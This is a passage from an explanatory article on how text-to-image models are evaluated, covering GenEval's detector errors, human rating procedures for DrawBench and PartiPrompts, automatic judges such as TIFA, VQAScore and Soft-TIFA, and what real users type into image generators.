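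The geometry also causes errors. If a suitcase is under a table, their boxes overlap heavily, and the program is likely to reject a correct picture. Annotators had more flexible instructions. They could accept one object as "above" another if it was higher in either the scene or the picture, and "left of" for a backpack that was both behind and to the left of a sandwich. Some of the disagreement between the program and the annotators therefore comes from different definitions of these words.

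*EPIC* (2026), which describes a system that inspects an image model's pictures and repairs or replaces the faulty ones, reports a similar result. The system's developers gave GPT-5.5 227 pictures that GenEval's program had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) did satisfy the prompt. These included a picture of a blue carrot that the detector had not found and one of three apples that it had counted as two. GPT-5.5 is not a human judge, and the developers had a motive to find fault with GenEval, because two rival methods beat theirs on it. They also checked only failures, so the result does not show how often the program passes a wrong picture.

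However, changes in the images explain only part of the widening gap. Suppose the program had always failed 17% of correct pictures and passed 17% of incorrect ones, which would fit the 83% agreement that Ghosh and colleagues measured. For a model that gets 42.5% of its pictures right, as annotators found for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out, and the program would report about 45%. For a model that gets 93.1% right, there would be few incorrect pictures to pass by mistake, and the program would report about 78%. The program actually reported 44.8% and 75.4%.

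This is a crude calculation, because the error rates surely vary between models and may not be equal in both directions. But it suggests that much of the gap comes from an old flaw that was hidden when models were weak. *DynEval* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that GenEval's detector often misses plainly visible objects even in real images. The table and toothbrush examples show that newer images cause errors too, but total scores can't show how much each cause contributes.

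### What a gain of two or three points means

According to Kamath and colleagues, papers usually report gains of 2–3 points on GenEval over the previous best model. Factors that have little to do with a model's ability can move the score by as much. Ghosh and colleagues found that the overall score varies by one or two points with the random starting noise. In the audit, rewriting the prompts raised the program's score by 5.8 points for Qwen-Image and 16.7 for Flux.1-dev. The program also underrates some models more than others, which turned Gemini's lead of 5.4 points over Bagel into a deficit of 3.4.

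Developers can also train a model on the scoring program by rewarding it for pictures that pass. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports a score of 0.95 from this training, and *PromptRL* (2026) reports 0.97. The *PromptRL* score is 15 points above the 82.1 out of 100 that Gemini got with rewritten prompts. Yet people accepted 96.7% of those Gemini pictures, so hardly any of the difference can come from accuracy, and most of it must come from how easily the detector recognizes the pictures. This training may also lower picture quality. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, models trained with and without a penalty for straying from the original model both scored 0.95, but the one trained without it did worse on every quality and preference measure when drawing DrawBench prompts.

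Researchers still report GenEval scores, sometimes with a caution. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) gives official scores of 0.87 for LongCat, 0.84 for Z-Image and 0.82 for BAGEL, but warns that a score below 0.95 does not imply an equal shortfall in correctness. Given the audit's evidence, these scores do not establish that LongCat follows prompts best of the three.

### Where GenEval still works

Despite its errors, the program detects large differences between models. Within each version of the prompts, the audit's table contains no case where the program reversed the order of two models that people scored more than six points apart. Both the program and people scored SD-XL well above Stable Diffusion 2.1 and well below Qwen-Image. Someone testing a small model, or one early in training, can still use the program to tell whether the model is closer to 45 or to 80.

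The category scores can be informative in the same way. IF-XL scored 0.13 on Position in 2023, which is far too low for detector errors alone to explain. Single object was never much use for ranking models, since every version of Stable Diffusion from 1.1 to SD-XL scored 0.97 or 0.98, but a low score would suggest that something is broken.

GenEval is probably also adequate for comparing two versions of one model if the developers have not trained on the scoring program and the change does not alter the look of the pictures. The detector should then make similar mistakes on both versions. To compare the leading models, Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, which uses prompts with up to ten atoms and scores images with a VQA model.

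## How the images are judged, and why that keeps prompts short

GenEval can use only prompts that its detector can check. Other ways of judging images also limit the prompts, though less obviously. Human raters will read only so much text, and programs that turn a prompt into questions need prompts that divide clearly into separate questions.

### What raters see and what users see

DrawBench raters see eight random pictures from each model, while PartiPrompts annotators see only one, which a program chose from sixteen. Someone using an image generator gets one picture, or perhaps four, and then has to accept the result or try again.

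The difference matters more than it may seem. Suppose model A draws the three cats and the dog correctly in 25% of its pictures and model B does so in 60%. If the pictures are independent, the chance of getting at least one correct picture is:

| Pictures made | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 4 | 68% | 97% |
| 8 | 90% | over 99% |
| 16 | 99% | over 99% |

B is more than twice as reliable on a single try, but the two would look equally good with sixteen tries and a perfect filter. The filter in the Parti experiments was CoCa, a network that compares numerical forms of the image and the text, much as CLIP does, so it probably lets some wrong counts through. Picking the best of sixteen should still hide part of the difference between a reliable model and an unreliable one, whereas a rater who sees eight random pictures sees both successes and failures.

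A product could filter images the same way, so Parti's method is not unrealistic. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that human ratings rose significantly when an automatic judge called VQAScore picked the best of nine images. For SD-XL, choosing from three was enough to help. Selecting images this way needs only the image model's pictures, and it also worked with DALL-E 3. But buyers who won't have such a filter should discount a best-of-sixteen score.

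Yu and colleagues used PartiPrompts to compare the 20-billion-parameter Parti with a 3-billion-parameter version. Annotators judged the larger model's picture the better match to the prompt on 62.7% of prompts, and the more realistic on 56.8%. The larger model matched prompts better under every challenge label, most clearly under Writing & Symbols, Perspective and Imagination, but the two were level in the Produce & Plants category. The filter helped both versions, so the gap on a single try may well be larger.

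A different potential problem with DrawBench is that its raters judge quality and alignment on the same pictures, so a better-looking set could win on alignment because of its looks. The results suggest that raters mostly judged the two separately. They preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on quality in all eleven categories, but on alignment in only seven. They preferred Imagen to GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model, on quality in ten categories and on alignment in eight.

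*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on a later model in the same family, describes a more careful procedure. Google ran a separate study for each question, and the raters who judged visual appeal never saw the prompt. Raters compared images side by side because their scores on a scale from 1 to 5 are hard to calibrate. For counting, they could instead report how many objects they saw.

### The comparison of text encoders

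The best evidence that DrawBench reveals differences MS-COCO captions miss is the test by Saharia and colleagues mentioned earlier. In all eleven DrawBench categories, raters preferred images made with the text encoder from T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, to those made with the encoder from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. The two encoders had scored about the same on MS-COCO captions.

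If the two versions had been equally good, T5-XXL would have had an even chance of winning each category and would have won all eleven about once in 2,048 tries. This treats the categories as roughly independent, which seems fair because each was rated separately. The difference on DrawBench is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the prompts alone explain the result. The MS-COCO comparison used smaller models and automatic measures, including CLIP score. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP's text encoder as a "bag of words" that confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". If T5-XXL's advantage lay in representing who does what to whom, CLIP score would have missed much of it on any list of prompts. Human raters might have seen some of it even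 on MS-COCO.

The test also shows that a prompt list can be too hard, since two models that both fail a prompt are as difficult to rank as two that both pass it. The 300-million-parameter versions did so badly on DrawBench that Saharia and colleagues trained billion-parameter versions to get a meaningful comparison.

T5-XXL won in all eleven categories, including Counting and Rare Words. That is enough to choose an encoder, but it gives little evidence about which skill improved most.

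### How far a result could move by chance

A model that wins 55% of DrawBench's prompts may be no better than its rival. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the preference rate and n is the number of prompts. For a 50% preference on 200 prompts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200), or about 7 points, so any result from 43% to 57% is compatible with a tie. The average DrawBench category has 18 prompts, which gives a margin of 23 points.

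| Prompts | Where that number occurs | Margin around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Rare Words in DrawBench | 37 points |
| 18 | An average DrawBench category | 23 points |
| 46 | Abstract in PartiPrompts | 14 points |
| 200 | All of DrawBench | 7 points |
| 1,600 | All of PartiPrompts | 2.5 points |

By this measure the 62.7% for the larger Parti model is solid, while a 60% preference in one DrawBench category would mean very little.

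The formula assumes that each prompt gives one clear win or loss, that the prompts are independent, and that they are a random sample of some larger set. It is also only a rough approximation for very small numbers, such as 7. None of the assumptions quite holds. DrawBench's 21 Text prompts reuse three scenes, which makes the true margin wider. But the formula treats a 13-to-12 split among raters as a full win, while a pooled preference rate counts it as almost a draw, and this makes the true margin narrower. The sampling assumption is the weakest, because Saharia and colleagues chose their prompts deliberately. At best, the margin shows how much the result might change with another list compiled in the same way. It doesn't show how the result would change with actual users' requests.

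A buyer who wants to know how a model will do on new prompts needs the larger margin of error, which is based on the number of prompts rather than the number of votes. If all 25 raters judge all 18 prompts in a category, there are 450 votes, and counting those shrinks the margin to about 5 points. That smaller margin only reflects how much the result might vary if other raters judged the same 18 prompts.

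A small DrawBench study by Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, illustrates the problem. They tested whether fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, partly on mismatched pairs of captions and images, made its pictures follow prompts better. They generated two rounds of pictures from the 104 prompts in the six categories most relevant to their question, and one researcher judged the resulting 208 pairs without knowing which model had made which picture. The tuned model won 60 comparisons and the original 33, with 115 ties.

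Excluding ties, the tuned model won 65% of 93 comparisons. The margin of error is 10 points, or somewhat more because the same prompts appear twice, so the advantage is probably real. Against a version tuned without the mismatched pairs, the model won 50 of 88 comparisons (57%). The margin of error is again 10 points, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not statistically significant.

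More than half the prompts ended in ties, either because both pictures were right or because both were wrong. The totals count both kinds of tie the same way, so they don't show whether both models succeeded or both failed on a prompt such as "A wine glass on top of a dog".

The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the margin of error shrinks, and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,070. Google settled on 2,500 ratings for each pair of models, on each question and each prompt list. Six models make fifteen pairs, so one question on one list took 37,500 ratings, and the whole project took 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people. At that scale, longer prompts add a lot of work for raters.

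### Three automatic judges

VQA models made it possible to judge thousands of pictures cheaply, without GenEval's restriction to objects that a detector can recognize.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, split the prompt into small questions. Given "A photo of three dogs", the language model GPT-3 first lists the elements: the photo, the number three, and the dogs. It then writes two questions for each element. For "three" these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the latter with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another language model tries to answer the questions from the prompt alone, and the method discards any question on which the two models disagree. When people checked 1,000 of the surviving questions, they found only seven unreasonable ones. Finally, a VQA model answers the questions by looking at the picture. The score is the share of expected answers:

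TIFA = (1/N) × Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, and âᵢ is the VQA model's answer. The bracketed term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't.

Lin and colleagues' method, VQAScore, uses a single question. For the prompt "The moon is over the cow", the VQA model has to say, yes or no, whether the picture shows that. The score is the probability that the VQA model assigns to "Yes":

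VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues built for GenEval 2, combines the two approaches. It has one question per atom, like a slimmer TIFA, but it keeps the probability pᵢ of each expected answer instead of marking the answer right or wrong. There are two ways to average the probabilities:

Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Soft-TIFA (geometric) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

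The arithmetic mean estimates the atom-level score. The geometric mean is meant to estimate the prompt-level score, because a single probability near zero makes the whole product small.

Kamath and colleagues work through the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven atoms. For a picture by Flux.1-dev, the VQA model gave a probability of 0.99 to the expected answer on five atoms: the bicycles, their color, the cows, their material, and the position. For the two counts, it gave only 0.00000008 to "four" and 0.00000005 to "three". The table shows how each method would score that picture. The VQAScore row uses an assumed 20% probability of "Yes" for illustration, and the TIFA row is calculated as if TIFA used the same seven questions.

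| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 5 expected answers out of 7 | 0.71 |
| VQAScore | Probability of "Yes" | 0.20 |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | Average of the seven probabilities | 0.71 |
| Soft-TIFA (geometric) | Seventh root of their product | 0.01 |

A user who needed four bicycles and three cows would reject this image, so the score of 0.71 is misleading for them, even though it correctly gives the share of atoms the image satisfies.

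The geometric mean is closer to the user's view, but it depends heavily on the VQA model's confidence. If only the number of bicycles were wrong, the probability above would give a score of about 0.10. If the VQA model had been less sure and given "four" a 5% chance, the same picture would score about 0.65. This partial credit for wrong details probably explains why the geometric scores are higher than human ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric score is 44.6 out of 100, while annotators found 31.0% of the pictures fully correct. The arithmetic score, 82.8, is much closer to the annotators' atom-level figure of 84.4.

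### How each method limits the prompts

Hu and colleagues built the TIFA benchmark from prompts in DrawBench, PartiPrompts and other sources, leaving out those their method could not handle well. They removed DrawBench's Misspellings and Rare Words categories, PartiPrompts' Abstract category, and every prompt shorter than three words. This left 161 of DrawBench's 200 prompts. Most of the others in the benchmark are MS-COCO captions and PartiPrompts. The 4,081 prompts average 10.5 words, the same as MS-COCO captions.

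TIFA's 25,829 questions are also unevenly spread, with 986 about counting and 11,355 about the presence of objects, people or animals. A model could get every count wrong and lose less than 4 points on the overall score.

Splitting a prompt into questions works badly when its meaning depends on how its parts fit together. Lin and colleagues give the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", for which a later question-splitting method produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" Both answers would be "yes" even if the picture showed the happy person sitting and the angry one talking on the phone.

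VQAScore avoids this by keeping the whole sentence together. Lin and colleagues tested it on Winoground, a set of paired captions and images in which the two captions use the same words in a different order. CLIP score correctly matched both captions to both images in 7.8% of cases, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, while people did so in 85.5%. VQAScore did two to five times as well as measures like CLIP score. But it gives only one number, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether the color or the count was wrong.

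Soft-TIFA checks every atom in a prompt and identifies any that are wrong in the image, because the same templates produce both the prompts and the questions. It can't be used unchanged on prompts written without a template, such as "A medieval painting of the wifi not working."

### How well the programs agree with people

Kamath and colleagues measure agreement by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the automatic judge gives a higher score to a random picture that annotators accepted than to a random one that they rejected. A judge that guessed would get 50%, and a perfect one 100%. The table gives the results on GenEval 2 prompts, with three VQA models answering the questions.

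| Method | Qwen2-VL | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 89.8 | 91.6 | 86.6 |
| VQAScore | 87.0 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | 92.2 | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| Soft-TIFA (geometric) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 90.6 |

The best combination is the geometric version of Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL, though Kamath and colleagues designed both the method and the prompts, so the test may favor their method. This result doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that one question about the whole prompt beats several small ones, because the prompts differ in what makes them hard. Winoground's are hard because the image must show correctly who does what, while GenEval 2's are hard mainly because many things must be right at once, which suits a checklist.

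The AUROC scores also overstate how well these methods judge images, because long prompts fail more often than short ones. Annotators accepted 58% of Gemini's pictures for three-atom prompts and 4% for ten-atom prompts. A method that ignored the picture and gave shorter prompts higher scores would reach an AUROC of about 75% on Gemini's pictures, well above the 50% expected from chance. Scores in the nineties are still much better than that, but a two-point gap between methods means less than it seems.

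Some skills are harder to judge than others. For the four strongest image models in the study, annotators marked verbs such as "chasing" as correct 65.0% of the time, but Soft-TIFA gave them only 31.4. Soft-TIFA's skill-by-skill results therefore make models look far worse at verbs than people think they are.

A judge's agreement with human annotators also falls as newer image models come out. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with VQA models from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each agreed well with annotators on pictures from image models older than itself, but less and less on pictures from newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, and Kamath and colleagues suggest this is because small questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar-looking pictures. It's also possible that newer image models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. The AUROC figures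 alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Hu and colleagues expected TIFA to become more reliable as VQA models improved, and the step from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL supports this. But a benchmark benefits only if it replaces the VQA model it uses as a judge, and scores from the new judge can't be compared with scores from the old one. Kamath and colleagues advise against proprietary judges such as GPT-4o, partly because their owners can change or withdraw them without warning.

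Google's Imagen 3 evaluation gives a rough idea of how this affects the ranking of strong models. Its version of VQAScore, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human ratings 80% of the time, while CLIP score got the order of the models wrong in most cases. An 80% agreement rate is good enough to screen models, but it could still mislead a buyer choosing between two close competitors.

### Learned preference scorers

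A preference scorer does not check the prompt item by item. Instead, it learns to predict which picture people will like. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, collected 136,892 comparisons of pictures made from 8,878 real user prompts. They trained a network to give the preferred picture in each pair the higher score, using the loss

loss = −log σ(f(T, x₁) − f(T, x₂))

where f is the score, T the prompt, x₁ the preferred picture and x₂ the other. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss is small when the preferred picture is well ahead.

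ImageReward picked the preferred picture 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIP score. Two annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so there was little room to score higher.

ImageReward's rankings depended on the prompts. Xu and colleagues ranked six image models by hand on real user prompts, and ImageReward's average scores on such prompts gave the same order. On MS-COCO captions, ImageReward moved DALL-E 2 from third to first and Openjourney, the human favorite, from first to third. Six models is a small sample, but only the prompts changed between the two ImageReward rankings.

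These scorers can be used on prompts about any subject, and they can learn from the prompts users write. But they are poor at checking whether an image matches its prompt, which is the purpose of skill benchmarks. On Winoground, ImageReward matched both captions to both images in 12.8% of cases, again below chance. A high score may mean that the image is accurate or only that it looks good.

### Why long prompts are hard to judge

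Kamath and colleagues state that the prompts in an automatic benchmark must be hard for the image model but not for the judge. "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass" met both conditions in 2022. "Matutinal" is hard for both the model and the judge, and "a rabbit" is no longer hard for either. Making a prompt longer is an easy way to make it harder for the model, but the prompt soon becomes hard for the judge too.

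CLIP score puts a hard limit on prompt length because CLIP can process at most 77 tokens. Parti's tokenizer splits the 67-word description of *The Starry Night* into 92 tokens. If CLIP's tokenizer produces about as many, CLIP drops roughly the last fifteen, or about eleven words. The prompt's final sentence, about the church spire and the rolling blue hills, is eleven words long, so a picture could leave out the church without lowering its score. The Pick-a-Pic scorer is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so it presumably has the same limit.

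People can read prompts longer than 77 tokens, but they don't do it well thousands of times. To test Imagen 3 on detailed prompts, Google used DOCCI, a set of photographs with captions that average 136 words. In a pilot, it used its usual method of showing raters two pictures and the prompt, and found that checking 100 or more words of detail was too difficult and cumbersome for them. At 240 words a minute, reading alone would take about 350 hours for 37,500 ratings of 136-word prompts, compared with 30 hours for prompts as short as DrawBench's.

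Google avoided this problem by showing raters the original photograph instead of the text. Raters judged which generated picture was closer to the photograph in content, ignoring style. This works only when a photograph exists, which rules out prompts such as "a horse riding an astronaut" and most of what people find exciting about image generators. It may also penalize a picture for differing from the photograph in details the caption didn't specify.

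An automatic judge built on a modern language model doesn't get tired, and Google ran its version of VQAScore on the 136-word prompts. But those scores are hard to verify. Google had checked the judge against human alignment ratings from the shorter lists, the only ones its raters could do. For the long prompts it had only the photograph comparisons, which also put Imagen 3 first. That agreement supports the overall order but doesn't show that the judge was right about individual pictures.

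A longer prompt also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, which matters when a picture passes only if every atom is judged correct. Suppose a judge is right about each atom 98% of the time, with independent errors. It will pass a perfect picture of a three-atom prompt 94% of the time (0.98³). That falls to 82% for ten atoms and 52% for the 32 atoms of *The Starry Night*, where the judge would fail nearly half of all perfect pictures. By contrast, the average atom-level score for perfect pictures stays at about 98% however long the prompt is. Benchmark designers who want the stricter prompt-level score, which is closer to what a user cares about, therefore have a reason to keep prompts short.

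Checklists help human raters the same way small questions help VQA models. For GenEval 2, annotators marked each atom of a prompt separately instead of giving one verdict, and in a pilot of 200 items, all three annotators agreed on 91%. This method could probably handle prompts with well over ten atoms, but each picture would take more work, with 32 decisions for the *Starry Night* prompt.

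## What people type into image generators

Benchmark designers keep prompts short to make judging manageable, but people who just want a picture have no reason to. In 2022, the most active users wrote prompts two or three times as long as benchmark prompts, though most of the extra length was probably style words. Beginners wrote prompts of about benchmark length and used almost no style words. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner because it consists mainly of averages, categories and filtered samples that companies and researchers have chosen to release.

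### Prompt logs from 2022

In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues analyzed three public collections of real prompts. One holds 145,074 prompts that 1,665 people sent to Midjourney through Discord over four weeks in June and July 2022. DiffusionDB holds 2.2 million prompts that 10,380 people sent to Stable Diffusion. The smallest, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), holds 34,190 prompts for an earlier open model and people's ratings of the resulting pictures.

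| Collection | Average terms | Median terms | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 27.2 | 20 | 426 |
| DiffusionDB | 30.3 | 26 | 540 |
| SAC | 17.5 | 15 | 62 |

A term can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The comma is the most common term in all three collections, and 77% of DiffusionDB's prompts contain one. Midjourney's terms also include settings, such as "16:9" for the picture's shape, and links to users' reference pictures. The table therefore overstates the number of words.

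T2I-CompBench's prompts average 9.6 words. Because they contain little punctuation, they average about ten terms, a third of DiffusionDB's average. For example, "a red flower and a yellow vase" is seven words and seven terms.

Counting only words, not commas, narrows the gap a little. For *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) collected 61,467 Stable Diffusion prompts from Lexica, an online gallery. The average prompt had 237 characters and eleven phrases after the first comma, so about eleven commas. If a word and the space after it take six characters, the average prompt has about 38 words, and commas make up a little over a fifth of its words and commas combined. Taking a fifth off DiffusionDB's average leaves about 24 words, two and a half times T2I-CompBench's figure.

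Measured prompt length depends on the unit counted. *PromptMap* (Adamkiewicz, Romanowski et al., 2025) reports an average of 38.0 tokens per prompt in DiffusionDB, a quarter more than the average number of terms.

In all three logs, the most common prompt length was only about ten terms, which would be ordinary in a benchmark. The averages are higher because of a long tail of much longer prompts.

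Averages over DiffusionDB prompts mostly describe heavy users. The median user sent 62 prompts, while the most active sent 19,556, nearly 1% of the collection.

### Subject, form and intent

Xie and colleagues use three categories from art theory to describe what a prompt contains. The subject is what the picture shows. The form is how it should look, including its medium, style and amount of detail. The intent is the mood or effect the user wants, which words such as "epic" or "moody" can express.

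Among the 50 most frequent terms in the three logs, Xie and colleagues assigned 25 to form, nine to subject and three to intent. The others were mostly punctuation marks and words like "of". In DiffusionDB, "detailed" appears in 30% of prompts and "artstation", the name of a site where artists show their work, in 22%. But a list of frequent terms exaggerates the share of style words, because people ask for thousands of subjects but reuse the same few style words.

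Shen and colleagues treated everything before a prompt's first comma as the subject and everything after it as modifiers. The subject took up 56 of the average prompt's 237 characters, or 24%. About three-quarters of the modifiers were general descriptions such as "highly detailed", "8k" and "sharp focus", and 14% were artists' names.

Even 24% may be too low for ordinary users. The comma rule is crude, since it would count the dog and the parrot in "a cat, a dog and a parrot" as modifiers. The Lexica sample also seems to lean toward elaborate prompts. "Artstation" appears as a modifier 46,357 times in its 61,467 prompts, a much higher rate than in DiffusionDB, although both collections came from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. Shen and colleagues built the sample by searching the gallery for 5,000 prompts and taking the 50 closest matches for each, so any style those 5,000 shared is probably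 overrepresented.

Modifiers affect the pictures. When Shen and colleagues removed them from a prompt for a treasure chest, Stable Diffusion drew a plain chest without the fine detail of the original. Users also had some reason to think that longer prompts worked better, because prompt length in SAC correlated weakly with picture ratings, at 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

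A user who adds "8k, sharp focus" is mostly asking for a more attractive picture, which is a matter of quality rather than alignment. Skill benchmarks barely measure the effect of such words. GenEval uses only prompts for photos, and its scoring program doesn't measure how good they look.

### A logged prompt and a benchmark prompt

One DiffusionDB user typed "Ibai Berto Romero as Willy Wonka, highly detailed, oil on canvas". This prompt has eleven words, or thirteen terms if commas are counted. DrawBench's "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass" has nine words and no commas. The table lists what each prompt requires.

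| The logged prompt | The benchmark prompt |
|---|---|
| The likeness of a particular person | Cats |
| The costume and manner of Willy Wonka | A dog |
| A lot of detail | Grass |
| The look of an oil painting | Exactly three cats |
| | Exactly one dog |
| | The animals sitting on the grass |

The benchmark prompt is shorter but contains more separate requirements, and anyone can check all six. The logged prompt has no counts, colors or positions. Its main requirement is a likeness, which only someone who knows the face can judge, and "highly detailed" has no clear threshold. The number of people is also uncertain. Berto Romero is a Spanish comedian, but "Ibai" may refer to the streamer Ibai Llanos, in which case the user wanted two people or a blend of both.

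A Midjourney prompt in the same study names one object, "hands", and specifies the style of the illustrators Karel Thole and Mike Mignola and a 2:3 format. GenEval's version would be something like "a photo of a hand", and its detector couldn't check even that because hands aren't among COCO's 80 object types.

Both logged prompts are short enough for DrawBench, so length is not the main difference between them and the benchmark's prompts. A model's Counting score is very weak evidence of whether it can draw a recognizable comedian.

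### Sessions and exploratory prompts

People in the logs tried one prompt, looked at the result and tried another, whereas benchmarks test each prompt on its own. Xie and colleagues treated consecutive prompts from one person as a single session if they came within 30 minutes of each other. The median session had four prompts on Midjourney and five in DiffusionDB, compared with one query in web search. The median change between consecutive prompts was three terms on Midjourney and five in DiffusionDB.

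Midjourney typically returned four pictures per prompt, so a median session of four prompts produced about sixteen. The program in the Parti experiments chose its best picture from the same number, but in a session a person chooses and can change the prompt along the way, so a model that fails on the first try may still be good enough. The logs don't show which picture the user kept, if any, so a four-prompt session may have ended in success or in the user giving up.

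Some users have only a vague idea and want to see several possibilities. Xie and colleagues call their prompts exploratory, and looked for signs of them in consecutive prompts that differed in exactly one term. Of the 60 most frequent replacements, 30 for each service, 33 looked exploratory, such as "man" to "woman" (216 times), "red" to "blue" (116 times) and "cat" to "dog" (89 times). Others looked like refinements or corrections, such as a fixed spelling.

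An exploratory prompt has no single right answer, which is a problem for any judge that scores a picture against the text. Someone who types "red" now and "blue" a minute later might have been happy with a blue picture the first time. But exploration still requires the model to follow the prompt. If the user changes "red" to "blue" and the picture stays red, they can't see the option they wanted to try, so a color score is still relevant to this kind of use.

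People also explore by submitting the same prompt repeatedly. One person in DiffusionDB did so 1,010 times, presumably to see how the images would vary. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, found the same habit among users of CivitAI, a site where hobbyists share modified versions of Stable Diffusion. They analyzed 5.9 million prompts from October 2023 to April 2024 and found that 40–50% of submissions were repeats. Their monthly totals suggest that the share rose from 40% in the first month to 55% in the last.

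### Beginners and hobbyists

Some log data suggests that people type very short prompts. The prompts shared by the most DiffusionDB users were "dream" (133 users), "stable diffusion" (91), "help" (89), "test" (86) and "cat" (69). On this evidence, the PartiPrompts prompt "a rabbit" looks quite realistic.

The list is weak evidence about typical prompts, however. The 133 people who typed "dream" were 1.3% of users, and fewer than 1% of distinct prompts came from more than one user. Two people are far more likely to type the same word than the same sentence, so the list favors short prompts. Xie and colleagues think the short prompts at the top came mostly from people testing the system, which is the natural reading of the prompt "test".

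A study of laypeople gives better evidence that people write short, plain prompts. For *Prompting AI Art* (2023), Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen paid 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to write three prompts each for an AI that makes digital art. The 375 prompts, collected in June 2022, averaged 12.5 words, close to DrawBench's 11.7. A few very long prompts raised the average, so a typical one was probably shorter.

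The participants mostly described landscapes, sunsets and animals in everyday language, as in "Dragon on the tower of a castle in a storm." That prompt could go into PartiPrompts unchanged. Another prompt, for a fluffy white puppy on the grass with a blue ball twice its size, combines colors, an activity and a size comparison. Numbers appeared in 7.2% of the prompts, close to the 9.5% of DrawBench prompts in its Counting category.

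Only one participant used a style modifier common among AI artists ("unreal engine", the name of a graphics program for games). The instructions asked for attractive artworks, yet a list of nine examples covers nearly all the prompts with any explicit style information. Hobbyists therefore seem to learn their style words in a community.

The study is a limited guide to real requests because the participants were paid 16 cents each, had a task set for them and saw no pictures before writing. Of the 125 participants, 18 gave instructions to the AI instead of describing a picture. Some treated it as a conversation partner, asking, for example, "Can you paint me a rendition of the Monalisa?" This counted as a mistake in 2022, but it is a normal way to ask a chat assistant for an image, and skill benchmarks written as captions don't test it.

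Fifty participants returned to improve their prompts after seeing the pictures. They added more than twice as many words as they removed, and the additions were often adjectives. For example, "flowers in winter" became "purple flowers in winter". Oppenlaender and colleagues judged a third of the new sets of pictures better, half about the same and 15% worse. The model was weak by later standards, so such changes may improve pictures more with newer models.

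Other people with little experience revised their prompts in a similar way. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had 60 people, more than half of them beginners with image generators, make a desktop wallpaper and a birthday-card picture. One of them began with "Interstellar space with gas clouds, galaxies and stars" and then added "with more focus on a planet with a dark shade". The addition is a real requirement, but a judge would struggle to decide how much focus is enough. Thirty-seven participants wrote more than three prompts per task, but the software required at least three, so this is weak evidence of how long people keep revising when they are free to stop.

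First prompts also leave out much of what people want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example "an app icon for hiking". A mountain, a boot or a backpack would each satisfy the prompt, but the user may like only one. The paper's system shows the user sets of pictures, asks which is closest, and writes a fuller prompt from the answers. In a study with 128 people, those who used the system rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher than a separate group who wrote prompts by hand.

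The rating comes from a test of the researchers' own system, but it is hard to explain unless the handwritten prompts were missing something. Wen and colleagues also tested automatic prompt rewriting with simulated users, and it barely improved how well the pictures matched the goal. Rewriting can add guessed details, but it can't reveal which ones the user cares about. A picture can therefore get a perfect alignment score and still disappoint the user.

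Experienced hobbyists are at the other extreme. On CivitAI, the 47% of users who repeated prompts in every month they were active wrote 72% of the distinct prompts. The 39% who never repeated a prompt wrote 3%, or about four each. The wording also became more formulaic over the seven months, with stock phrases such as "masterpiece, best quality". A random sample of prompts from such a site would mostly represent its regulars, while sampling one prompt per user would give occasional visitors far more weight. Both samples are valid, but they would probably produce quite different benchmarks.

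### Requests in 2025 and 2026

Prompts for Adobe's image generator, Firefly, averaged 23 characters in January 2025 and 47 in December, according to Adobe's *“Halftone” “nostalgia” and more* (2026). Some DrawBench prompts are about as long: "Five cars on the street." has 24 characters, and the prompt for three cats and a dog has 43. The average Lexica prompt from 2022 was five times as long as the average Firefly prompt in December 2025.

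Adobe attributes the growth in prompt length to users' increasing skill, to its prompt suggestions, and possibly to the arrival in Firefly of Google's Nano Banana, a model that favors longer prompts. Because of the suggestions, some of the added text is in Adobe's words. The average also covers prompts in several languages, and a sentence in Chinese or Japanese needs far fewer characters than one in English. Many of Adobe's customers are professional designers, but the average combines them with everyone else, so it can't show how designers write.

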